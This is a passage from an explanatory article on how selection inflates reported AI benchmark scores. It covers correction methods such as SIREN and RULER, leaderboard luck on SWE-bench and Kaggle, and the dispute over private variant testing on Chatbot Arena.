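Automated tuning complicates all this, because a program may write and test many prompts before anyone sees a score. Zhang and colleagues argue that the developer should then evaluate the whole procedure. The target quantity is the average score on new questions if the same tuning program ran again with the same budget and the developer deployed whatever it returned. Their method, SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN), covers the last part of this procedure. It works as follows:

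1. The tuning program finishes, and the developer freezes a shortlist of its candidates.
2. SIREN takes a pool of questions that the tuning program never used and splits it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. The scoring half gives each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores. The held-out half then measures the weighted average of the candidates.
4. SIREN repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.
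5. To find the uncertainty, it randomly reweights the questions 2,000 times. A question can affect the result directly, through the held-out scores, or indirectly, by changing the weights, and the calculation includes both effects. It doesn't have to run any model again.

The weights are there because a strict choice of the top scorer is unstable. When two candidates are close, the winner changes from split to split, and the reweighting does not account for all of the resulting uncertainty. In simulations with two candidates, 95% intervals based on a strict choice contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on weights.

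Another simulation compared two equally good systems on 500 questions. One developer reported the best of 50 candidates and the other the best of three. The first score was inflated by 4.0 points and the second by 1.5, so the developer who had searched more appeared to win 94% of the time. SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.4 points of the truth. It never produced a false winner, but it required that the two intervals not overlap, which is a much stricter test than comparing two scores.

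Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on real models. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using two tuning programs and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. For each subject and program, the best shortlisted candidate's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, while SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of that value. The highest score correctly showed whether the tuned prompts beat the default in 109 of the 176 cases, and SIREN did so in 167.

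These results make SIREN look better than it is, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal. A candidate that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the pair's combined score is 35.25%, barely above the plain average of 35%. The best candidate on a shortlist should score higher than the average candidate even without bias.

A fairer comparison in the same paper measures each method against its own target on new data. In that comparison, the highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both were right about the default in 165 of 176 cases. One likely reason is that most of the search had used other questions, so the final choice from the shortlist added little inflation. A developer planning to deploy the single best candidate would have done just as well by reporting its score on the separate pool.

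SIREN's formal guarantees also treat the tuning run and its shortlist as fixed. They don't cover how much the result might have changed if the tuning program had run again, which was part of the original question.

The same experiments show that a statistical model can overcorrect. PromptEval, an existing method, saves money by testing each prompt on only some of the questions and predicting the remaining results. With 5% of the results on one set of math tests, its estimate for the winning prompt was more than 8 points below the reference value. With 20% or more, the estimate was 1.3 to 2.0 points above it.

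### Which correction to use

Berman and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of corrections. They simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total, repeating each setting 20,000 times. They varied the true gap between the options from zero to one standard deviation of a single outcome, and judged nine methods on bias, squared error, interval coverage and regret. No method was best at everything. For someone who wants to know the true average of the option they picked, the recommendations are roughly these:

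| Goal | Options equally good | Moderate gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bias | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Raw score |
| Low squared error | Shrinkage or bootstrap | Shrinkage or raw score | Raw score |
| Reliable interval | Sample splitting | Empirical likelihood or hybrid | Ordinary interval |
| Low regret | No difference | Choice by raw score | Choice by raw score |

The *bootstrap* in the table redraws the data at random many times and records how much each new winner's score exceeds the same option's average in the original data. It then subtracts the average excess. This corrects too little in a tie, because the bootstrap treats the luck already in the original averages as real differences. For the ten equal variants, it would subtract about 2.0 of the 2.9 points. For squared error in a tie, the paper's summary table recommends shrinkage, but its conclusion recommends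 the bootstrap.

*Empirical likelihood* is the paper's own contribution. It builds an interval by measuring how much the observations must be reweighted to fit each possible value, and it uses a different cutoff when the leaders are nearly tied. It was the most reliable method in small samples when each outcome was a success or a failure, as benchmark answers usually are, while intervals from sample splitting and the hybrid method missed the true value too often.

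Berman and colleagues then repeated the comparison with data modeled on a commercial platform for website experiments, where 82% of changes had no effect. With few options, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage had the lowest squared error. When the number of options rose to ten, shrinkage and the bootstrap matched cross-fitting on bias, and the bootstrap had the lowest squared error.

The "large gap" column applies to fewer AI comparisons than it might seem. In the largest simulated experiments, a large gap was about four standard errors of the difference between the two options. Two models that each answer 500 questions independently would have to score about ten percentage points apart to match that. Most comparisons between variants of one model are much closer, so their winning scores need correcting.

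Removing the bias from a selected score usually makes the estimate noisier. This can be the wrong tradeoff for a company that wants to know whether the winner beats its current model, because it needs a precise estimate of the difference. Berman and colleagues point out that the added noise can hide a real improvement, so that the company keeps the worse model.

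## How much of a lead on a public leaderboard is luck?

Machine-learning researchers call the highest score reported on a benchmark the *state of the art* and usually compare new methods with it. In *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) point out that this score is the maximum of a sample. It therefore tends to be too high, even if each model was tested only once and nobody had seen the questions.

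In their main example, 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, compete on a test of 3,000 items. The winner scores 91.7% on average. A new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around 90%, would be significantly better than all of the 1,000 by the usual standard. But it has only about a one-in-ten chance of scoring 91.7% or more, so a researcher who compares its score with the winner's will usually conclude, wrongly, that it is worse.

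The inflation is unusually large when a thousand classifiers are identical and independent. If their true accuracies are instead spread evenly from 87.5% to 90% and their errors have a correlation of about 0.36, the winning score averages 91.0%, and the inflation falls from 1.7 points to 1.0.

Møllersen and Holsbø also estimated the true state of the art in contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In one, 3,498 teams predicted obesity categories for 13,840 test cases, and the winner scored 91.16%. When the researchers treated every team's score as its true score and simulated the contest, the winner averaged 91.59%. The real winner scored less, so the best true score was probably below 91.16%. They then cut off the top of the score distribution until the simulated winner's score matched the real one, which gave an estimate of 90.62% for the best true score. That is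 only about half a point lower, but 1,134 teams scored above 90.62%, so the winner's lead over about a third of the field could be luck.

The same method left the winning score unchanged in a contest to identify diseases in photos of cassava leaves. The winner scored 91.32% on about 15,000 images and the runner-up scored 90.43%, a gap that is unlikely to be luck with that many images.

### How RULER works

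The Kaggle estimates used only each team's overall score. Xu and colleagues use the record of which tasks each model solved, which lets them account for the luck that models share. Their method is called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), and it doesn't require running any model again. On SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 tasks and 173 entries, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every entry's result on each task.
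2. Rank all the entries again by their scores on these 268 tasks.
3. Take the new winner and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the 268 tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences. The average is about 1.5 points.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500. This gives an adjustment of 1.1 points for first place.

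The same calculation gives an adjustment for each lower place. Two entries tie for first on the real leaderboard, so RULER gives each the average of the first-place and second-place adjustments, 0.9 points.

An ordinary bootstrap, which would draw 500 tasks instead of 268, corrects too little when models are tied because it treats an accidental lead as real. Lengthening the benchmark doesn't fix this, because the accidental lead and the noise shrink at the same rate. Drawing fewer tasks reduces the problem by adding noise to the resamples while the accidental lead stays the same size. For equally good models with normally distributed errors, the ordinary bootstrap recovers 71% of the inflation on average, and RULER's 268-task resamples recover 81%.

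Even smaller resamples would recover more of the inflation, but they hide real differences between models. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 60% on a 500-task benchmark. The better model nearly always wins, so picking the winner inflates its score by less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracts about 0.2 points with 268-task resamples and 0.8 points with 41-task resamples.

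Using resamples of 268 tasks is a compromise between these two errors. With resamples of 12 tasks, the first-place adjustment on SWE-bench Verified would be 1.9 points instead of 1.1.

### What the audit found

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks, seven of which are in the table below. Their leaderboard snapshots date from August 2024 to April 2026, so the scores show how much luck affected those leaderboards, not what the best current models can do.

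| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Adjustment (points) | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 2.20 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 0.90 | 13 |
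| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench, prompts from real users | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 0.09 | 2 |

The adjustments ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The two largest were on tests with only 50 tasks. The size of the leader's margin also matters. The retail and telecom tests both have 114 tasks, but the retail adjustment is twelve times as large because the telecom leader was so far ahead that it would usually have ranked first without luck.

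With 173 equally good entries and independent errors, luck would have inflated the top score on SWE-bench Verified by nearly five points. The estimated inflation is much lower, at 0.9 points, because the entries attempt the same tasks and most are far behind the leaders.

The last column comes from the same resamples. RULER finds the range that covers the middle 80% of each entry's ranks. It then goes down the leaderboard and puts entries in the same tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. Both leaders on SWE-bench Verified have ranges from 1 to 6, and 13 entries have ranges that include rank 6. The two leaders each finish first in about 30% of resamples, and the third-place entry does in 26%.

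That third entry scored 78.8%, which is 0.4 points, or two tasks, behind the leaders. After adjustment, the leaders score 78.3% and the third entry 78.2%, so by this estimate about three-quarters of the lead is luck. The leaders' advantage over the three entries tied for fifth shrinks much less, from 2.4 points to 2.1. These are averages for leaderboard positions, so they can't show how lucky a particular entry was.

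Gains that set new records on SWE-bench Verified are often about as small as the estimated inflation in the top score. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the 0.9 points by which Xu and colleagues estimate the current leaders' score is inflated. Those seven entries may still have been better than the ones they replaced, because the old records were probably inflated too, and the 0.9-point estimate is for the leaderboard of February 2026, not the one each newcomer faced. Comparing the old and new leaders directly on the same 500 tasks would be a better test.

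### Testing the correction

Xu and colleagues first tested RULER on held-out tasks. They split each benchmark in half at random, ranked the models on one half and measured the winner on the other, and repeated this 200 times. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points after. Both errors are larger than on the full benchmarks, because ranking on half the tasks inflates the winner's score about 1.4 times as much.

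The results behind this average are uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, it fell from 7.8 points only to 3.2, and on the airline test RULER overcorrected by 1.6 points. RULER also slightly increased the error on two benchmarks with a clear leader. For example, on the telecom test a score that had been 0.2 points too high became 0.4 points too low.

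The second test used 100 simulated leaderboards with known true scores, modeled on SWE-bench Verified. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average before correction and by 0.21 after it. The ordinary bootstrap left an average excess of 0.46 points. Shrinkage left 1.10, probably because the 173 entries differ so much in ability that the formula treats nearly all of the winner's lead as real. A correction based on splitting the tasks left 0.06 points, but it was noisier.

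RULER had the smallest typical error of the four methods, but it was still 1.55 points, compared with 1.97 for the raw score. Most of the remaining error is ordinary noise, which no correction can remove. Adding tasks would reduce both the noise and the inflation. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to lower the expected inflation of first place to half a point.

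### Which models could be the best?

RULER doesn't guarantee that the best model is in its top tier. The size of its tiers also depends on the 80% setting. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 entries at 80%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, instead builds a set that should contain the truly best model at least 95% of the time.

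It uses *multiple comparisons with the best*, a method Hsu (1984) developed in *Constrained simultaneous confidence intervals for multiple comparisons with the best*. As the statistical software company Minitab explains, the method puts a confidence interval around the difference between each option and the best of the others. It rules out an option if the interval shows that the option is worse.

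One way to find the set of models that could be the best is to resample the prompts, keeping all the models' scores on each prompt together, and measure how much the differences between models vary by chance. The margin of error has to be wide enough to cover all the comparisons at once. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026), which builds sets of this kind, used margins of about 2.6 standard errors in one analysis and 3.3 in another, compared with the usual 1.96 for a single comparison. If the standard error of a difference is 1.5 points, a margin of 3.3 standard errors keeps every model within about five points of the leader in the set. A model in the set may still be worse than the leader, but the test results don't rule it out as the best.

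*The Leaderboard Lottery* applied this to six tasks with data modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The model with the highest score was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time, but they held between 8 and 35 models.

Such a low success rate may matter little to someone choosing a model. When many models are nearly equal, the winner is often not the best, but it may be only slightly worse. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, two models had true scores of 50% and 50.5% on a 500-task benchmark. The worse model won 43% of the time, but the winner's true score was on average only 0.2 points below the better model's. The low success rate matters more to a developer who wants to advertise having the best model.

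Some leaderboards have an identifiable winner. Zrnic and Fithian found one in their analysis of Chatbot Arena, although *The Leaderboard Lottery* found unstable winners in a simulated version of the Arena. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the Arena's votes could change the top model. However, Huang et al. searched for the most influential votes, so their result doesn't measure how often chance alone would change the winner.

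### Tasks that aren't independent

RULER treats a benchmark's tasks as independent draws from a larger population. But the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 repositories, and a model that handles one repository well may do well on all of its tasks. When Xu and colleagues allowed results on tasks from the same repository to vary together, the first-place adjustment rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to four.

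Part of that drop may come from the method. RULER rescales the scores to 500 tasks but leaves the standard rank ranges at 268. The repository version works at the full 500-task scale, so its ranges can be narrower for that reason alone. The figure of 13 is therefore much less certain than the 0.9-point adjustment.

The adjustment was more sensitive on the telecom test. Its tasks fall into three categories, and allowing results within each category to vary together raised the adjustment from 0.18 points to 1.05. Three groups are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result shows that a lead can look more secure than it is when many tasks are alike. The choice of subjects also matters on exams. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, by Neuhof and Benjamini, found that model rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro.

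The proof behind RULER also assumes that models fall into clearly separated groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group. Xu and colleagues present this as a simplification. The true scores of real models can differ by about as much as the noise, and the correction may then leave some inflation or remove too much.

RULER also treats each model's recorded answers as fixed, although a new run could produce different ones. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek studied a math contest and a test of tool use. They found that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty in scores, but that the rankings hardly changed.

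### Checking the ranking repeatedly

People often check a ranking many times while results are still coming in, and each check is another chance to see a misleading lead. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the rankings 200 times. Methods designed to be wrong 5% of the time after a single check produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51% of runs.

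Khosravi and Huo solve this by imagining a gambler for each pair of models. On every question, the gambler bets that model A will score higher than model B. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to profit, and has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. Winning that much is therefore good evidence that A is better, however often anyone checks. Khosravi and Huo combine the bets for all pairs to rule out whole rankings. The guarantee requires a fixed list of models, so it doesn't cover a public leaderboard that keeps adding new ones.

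### Large gaps

Large gaps remain after these corrections. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a statistical software package, compares nine older models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and corrects for all 36 possible pairs. Gaps of 1.0 and 1.3 points between neighbors in the ranking are not statistically significant, but gaps of 5.7 and 6.2 points clearly are. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 2024 version of its successor, GPT-4, are about 14 points apart, far more than any adjustment in Xu and colleagues' audit.

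The *evalci* analysis used only overall scores, so it may have missed smaller differences that question-by-question results would show. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Claims about their ranking held up only when the analysis both matched the models' answers question by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

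These methods correct only for the models they include. If a developer tests twenty variants privately and submits the best one, the other nineteen never appear in the data, and the correction will be too small.

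## How far can unreported private tests raise a model's rank?

Developers can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Estimates of how much this raises the score have ranged from 11 to 100 rating points. Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate luck in the voting from real differences between the models tested.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena, now Arena) types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena counts only votes cast before the visitor sees the models' names.

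A plain win rate would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore fits a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives every model a rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. If A's rating is d points higher than B's, then:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the time, one with a 50-point lead wins 57%, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. The ratings are fitted to make the recorded votes most probable, so two models can be compared through shared opponents even if they were never matched directly.

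When two models are almost evenly matched, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points. After 3,000 votes, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points. After 1,000 votes, the rating's standard error is 11 points.

### The 27 variants before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came largely from researchers at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, they ran a script that collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. The question also kept the researchers' own votes from counting, because the site discards battles in which a model reveals its identity. On the main leaderboard, 27 unreleased models identified themselves as Meta's shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Ten identified themselves as Google's and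 seven as Amazon's. Another 16 identified themselves as Meta's on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

Identifying a model's maker from its own answers isn't fully reliable, especially since other companies build on Meta's Llama models, but the organizers didn't dispute the count in their reply to the paper. Private testing was common, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

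Meta's launch announcement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison in *llama 4*, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The model that followed the 27 tests entered the leaderboard in second place, according to the abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The model that people could download was a different version. The organizers complained, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the ranked version to appeal to human voters. The standard Maverick was in 32nd place on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

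The models that ranked second and 32nd were different, so the drop between them isn't evidence of regression to the mean. We also can't calculate how much Meta gained from choosing among its variants, because the researchers never saw the private scores. They relied on simulations and a small live test.

### The simulation and the live test

The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gave a family of variants an average rating of 1200 and recorded the best measured rating as the number of variants grew. The paper's summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but its main text reports about 50 points from 20. These results can't both describe the same simulation, because the gain rises with the number of variants.

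The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier version. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the organizers' side, criticizes a claimed gain of 100 points from 20 variants and objects that the simulation only drew scores from a normal distribution. The current text describes simulated battles instead, and its appendix repeats the 50-point figure. The published version's abstract gives no figure. The paper's claim is therefore best read as a gain of 50 points from 20 variants.

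For the live test, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, in March 2025 without telling the organizers they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the difference between the copies has a standard error of about 15 points, and identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

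The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. The standard error of this 38-point difference is about 17 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 4 to 72 points. The paper describes the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained, which suggests that the gap may have been selected for being large.

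### The organizers' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the size of the effect and the idea that it is a fault. In LMArena's simulation, which started from real Arena data, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points. LMArena adds that this bias shrinks towards zero as new people vote on the released model.

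They also point out that the error intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the scores are consistent with each other. They argue that any larger gain has to come from a better model. If a developer has several candidates and the votes show which one people prefer, the leaderboard has helped both the developer and the public.

The organizers defend the system's fairness by saying that any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. Their rules for unreleased models have been public since March 2024. By their count, they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The critics found no private tests by academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once.

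The point about overlapping intervals is correct, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a developer can gain by publishing the higher score even when the two copies are identical. The gain is half the gap between the two scores, so it was 8.5 points here and would be about 6 on average.

### How much of the gain is luck?

We can use the expected-maximum multipliers given earlier to calculate the spread of scores that each claimed gain requires. Each variant on the Arena is tested on its own questions by its own voters, so we can reasonably treat the errors as independent. The table assumes that every variant gets 3,000 votes. Spreads are standard deviations, and all figures except the number of variants are in rating points.

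| Claimed gain | Variants | Spread of measured ratings | Spread of true ratings | Part of the gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 65 | 65 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 54 | 53 | 1 |
| 50 | 20 | 27 | 26 | 3 |
| 11 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 11 |

A gain of 50 points from picking the best of 20 variants requires the measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Voting noise has a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so the variants' true ratings would need a standard deviation of about 26. Roughly 47 of the 50 points would then be a real advantage over the average variant and only 3 would be winner's curse, and a larger gain from the same number of variants would owe even less to luck.

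The organizers' 11 points, by contrast, are all luck, because their variants were identical. The simple formula gives 14 points for 50 identical variants. Ties may explain the difference, because a tie counted as half a win adds less noise than a win or a loss. If 40% of votes were ties, the formula would also give 11.

The organizers estimated how much the winner's rating exceeds its own true rating, while the critics estimated how much it exceeds a typical variant's rating, so the two figures could both be right. But the organizers are right to object when *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the whole gain a bias. The paper stresses that the gain would remain even with unlimited votes, but the part that would remain is the real superiority of the chosen variant.

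The true spread among real variants is harder to estimate. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B would suggest about 24 points, close to the 26 needed to produce the critics' figure, but they are only one pair and may have been chosen for their large gap.

For Meta's 27 variants, luck would have added at most about 13 points if each had 3,000 votes, and less if the variants really differed. In the part of the table where the Aya models ranked, models were about four points apart on average, so 13 points would have moved a model up about three places, and a real gain of 50 points would have moved it up about twelve.

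Whether a real gain is fair depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a model to use wants the released model's rating, regardless of how many other variants the company tested, but that rating could mislead someone comparing companies. In another of the critics' simulations, a company with a weaker family of models tested several variants, published the best and outranked a company with a stronger family that submitted only one.

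A model with a real advantage on the Arena may also have little advantage elsewhere. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which Cohere's researchers fine-tuned a small model three times with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a developer could choose or train a variant to suit Arena voters without making it better in general.

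### Fresh votes and new rules

If the private votes stay in the rating, the bias disappears more slowly than the organizers claim. Suppose a developer picks a variant using 3,000 votes and its rating is 11 points too high. The later votes are unbiased, so the inflation shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. It is still 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes, and falls to about one point only after 27,000.

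LMArena (2025) introduced a "provisional" label in its policy of May 27, 2025. The label applied to a model if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and was removed after 2,000 fresh votes. The threshold of ten was generous, because with 3,000 votes each, the best of ten identical variants gains about 10 points by chance, compared with 13 for the best of 27.

The site later dropped the threshold. Since September 18, 2025, it has labeled a model "preliminary" if the developer tested it anonymously before release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, keeps this label until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but doesn't specify a number. To address the problem Llama 4 exposed, the policy also requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the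 tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

The critics had asked the site to cap private variants, perhaps at three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. The site did neither. A newer, undated policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. It requires at least 1,000 votes for a stable rating, though more is typical, according to the policy. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points by chance.

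If the site published all the private scores, readers could apply the corrections described earlier for known candidates. Without those scores, readers usually don't even know how many variants were tested.

### How many hidden tries could a lead survive?

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, turn the problem around. They don't try to guess how many variants a developer tested. They calculate how many it could have tested before its published lead over a particular competitor stopped being convincing. The method works as follows:

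1. Divide the published lead by its standard error.
2. Suppose that the developer privately tested k variants and that none is truly better than the competitor. A large lead is then most likely if all k are exactly as good as the competitor, so use that case.
3. Calculate the chance that the best of the k would lead by at least the published amount.
4. Find the largest k for which this chance is no more than 5%.

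The answer depends on how similar the variants' errors are, which outsiders can't observe. Yang and Chen therefore repeat the calculation for different assumed correlations and plot a *sensitivity curve*, which shows the largest number of hidden tries the lead could survive if the errors of every pair of variants had at least a given correlation.

Without selection, a lead must be at least 1.64 standard errors to pass this one-sided test. With 27 hidden variants, a typical competitor and a minimum correlation of 0.56, the threshold rises to 2.68 standard errors, the same as for 14 independent variants. If the minimum correlation is 0.86, the 27 variants are equivalent to about five independent ones, and the threshold is 2.31.

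The curve uses the minimum correlation rather than the average because a family of near-copies plus one very different model may have a high average correlation, even though the different model gives the developer another real chance at a lucky score.

A lead that survives shows that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the competitor, though not necessarily the published one. The guarantee also requires that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any benchmark results, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps building new variants in response to the scores.

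### How similar are sibling models?

To find realistic correlations, Yang and Chen trained 80 variants of four openly available base models and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table shows the median correlation between pairs of siblings, calculated in two ways. *LoRA* is a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. *QLoRA* is a version that needs less memory.

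| Base model and training | Variants | All questions pooled | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, full fine-tuning | 5 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 5 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | 20 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QLoRA | 20 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, QLoRA | 20 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on preferences with QLoRA | 10 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

A leaderboard that ranks models by the plain average of their benchmark scores gives GSM8K's 1,319 questions as much weight as MMLU's 14,042. The GSM8K score is much noisier because it rests on fewer questions, and it contributes about 91% of the luck in the average. For the first family in the table, the correlation between siblings is 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K. Weighting these by their shares of the luck gives 0.45, close to the measured 0.46. Pooling all the questions and checking how often two siblings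 get the same ones right gives a much higher figure, about 0.90, because most of the questions come from MMLU.

The lower figure is the right one for correcting a score on this leaderboard, because a correction based on 0.90 would underestimate the inflation by more than half.

These results come from treating the benchmark's questions as independent draws. Yang and Chen also redrew MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, as if a new version of the exam might cover different fields, and the correlation for the same family rose from 0.46 to 0.92. Models in the family share strengths and weaknesses across subjects, so a different mix of subjects would raise or lower all their scores together. MMLU's share of the chance variation in the average rose from 9% to 87%.

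This reversal doesn't make selection much less harmful. The shares imply that redrawing subjects increases the total variance of the average nearly sevenfold, but almost all of the increase is luck that the sibling variants share. The luck particular to each variant, which inflates the winner's score, stays about the same size. A correlation is therefore useful only together with the standard error from the same kind of resampling.

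Models within a public family look somewhat more alike than those in most of the specially trained families. In twelve families from the original version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the average correlation on the ranked score ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and no pair of models fell below 0.56. But in a broader survey of 45 families on MMLU-Pro, 17 had at least one pair below that level. None of these results measure how similar a large company's private variants are.

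From 135,632 public Chatbot Arena battles, Yang and Chen estimate that the errors of models from the same developer have a correlation of about zero, largely because the models take part in separate battles. This supports treating the Arena variants as independent. In the same data, the experimental Llama 4 model ranked in the top ten, but its lead was only 1.0 standard errors, which would be too small to be significant even if there had been no unreported private tests.

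### The audit

Yang and Chen then checked 394 pairs of neighbors on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, each pair from different developers. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model was not significantly better, even without any allowance for unreported private tests. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. The higher-ranked model may still be better in many of these pairs, but the test was too short to show it. Neighbors in a table of 395 models are bound to be close, so the result doesn't apply to larger gaps.

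Hidden selection could therefore change the verdict on only three pairs, which were the leads held by the top three models. First place had a lead of 2.61 standard errors, and its sensitivity curve includes these points:

| Minimum correlation between variants | Hidden variants survived, basic calculation | Hidden variants survived, allowing for errors in the estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
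| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

For the result to survive 27 hidden variants under the stricter calculation, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.85. In the most similar of the twelve public families, the lowest correlation between any two models was 0.79. However, 27 is the number of variants Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, and nobody has shown that this model's developer tested anywhere near as many. Redrawing MMLU's subjects hardly changes the conclusion, because it raises both the model's correlation with its competitor and the correlation among its sibling models.

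Third place is no longer statistically supported with as few as three hidden variants. The second-place lead of 3.26 standard errors remains significant with 27 hidden variants under the Bonferroni correction, whatever the correlation. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-place model's lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant with 27 hidden variants and a minimum correlation of 0.56, even after the adjustments for estimated inputs.

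## Do reported training gains survive more runs?

A paper on a new training method often compares one model trained the new way with one trained the old way. The gap between their scores depends on the method, but also on several kinds of luck:

| Source of luck | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The order of the training data and the answers the model tries during training | More training runs |
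| Sampled answers | The same model's answers to the same question | More answers per question |
| Choice of checkpoint | Which saved copy of the model (*checkpoint*) the developer reports | Choosing on separate questions, or in advance |
| Test questions | How well this set of questions happens to suit the model | More questions |

Sampling more answers from the same model to the same questions directly reduces only the luck in sampled answers. It also makes a checkpoint less likely to be picked because of lucky answers, but it can't show how the results would have differed with another training seed or another set of questions.

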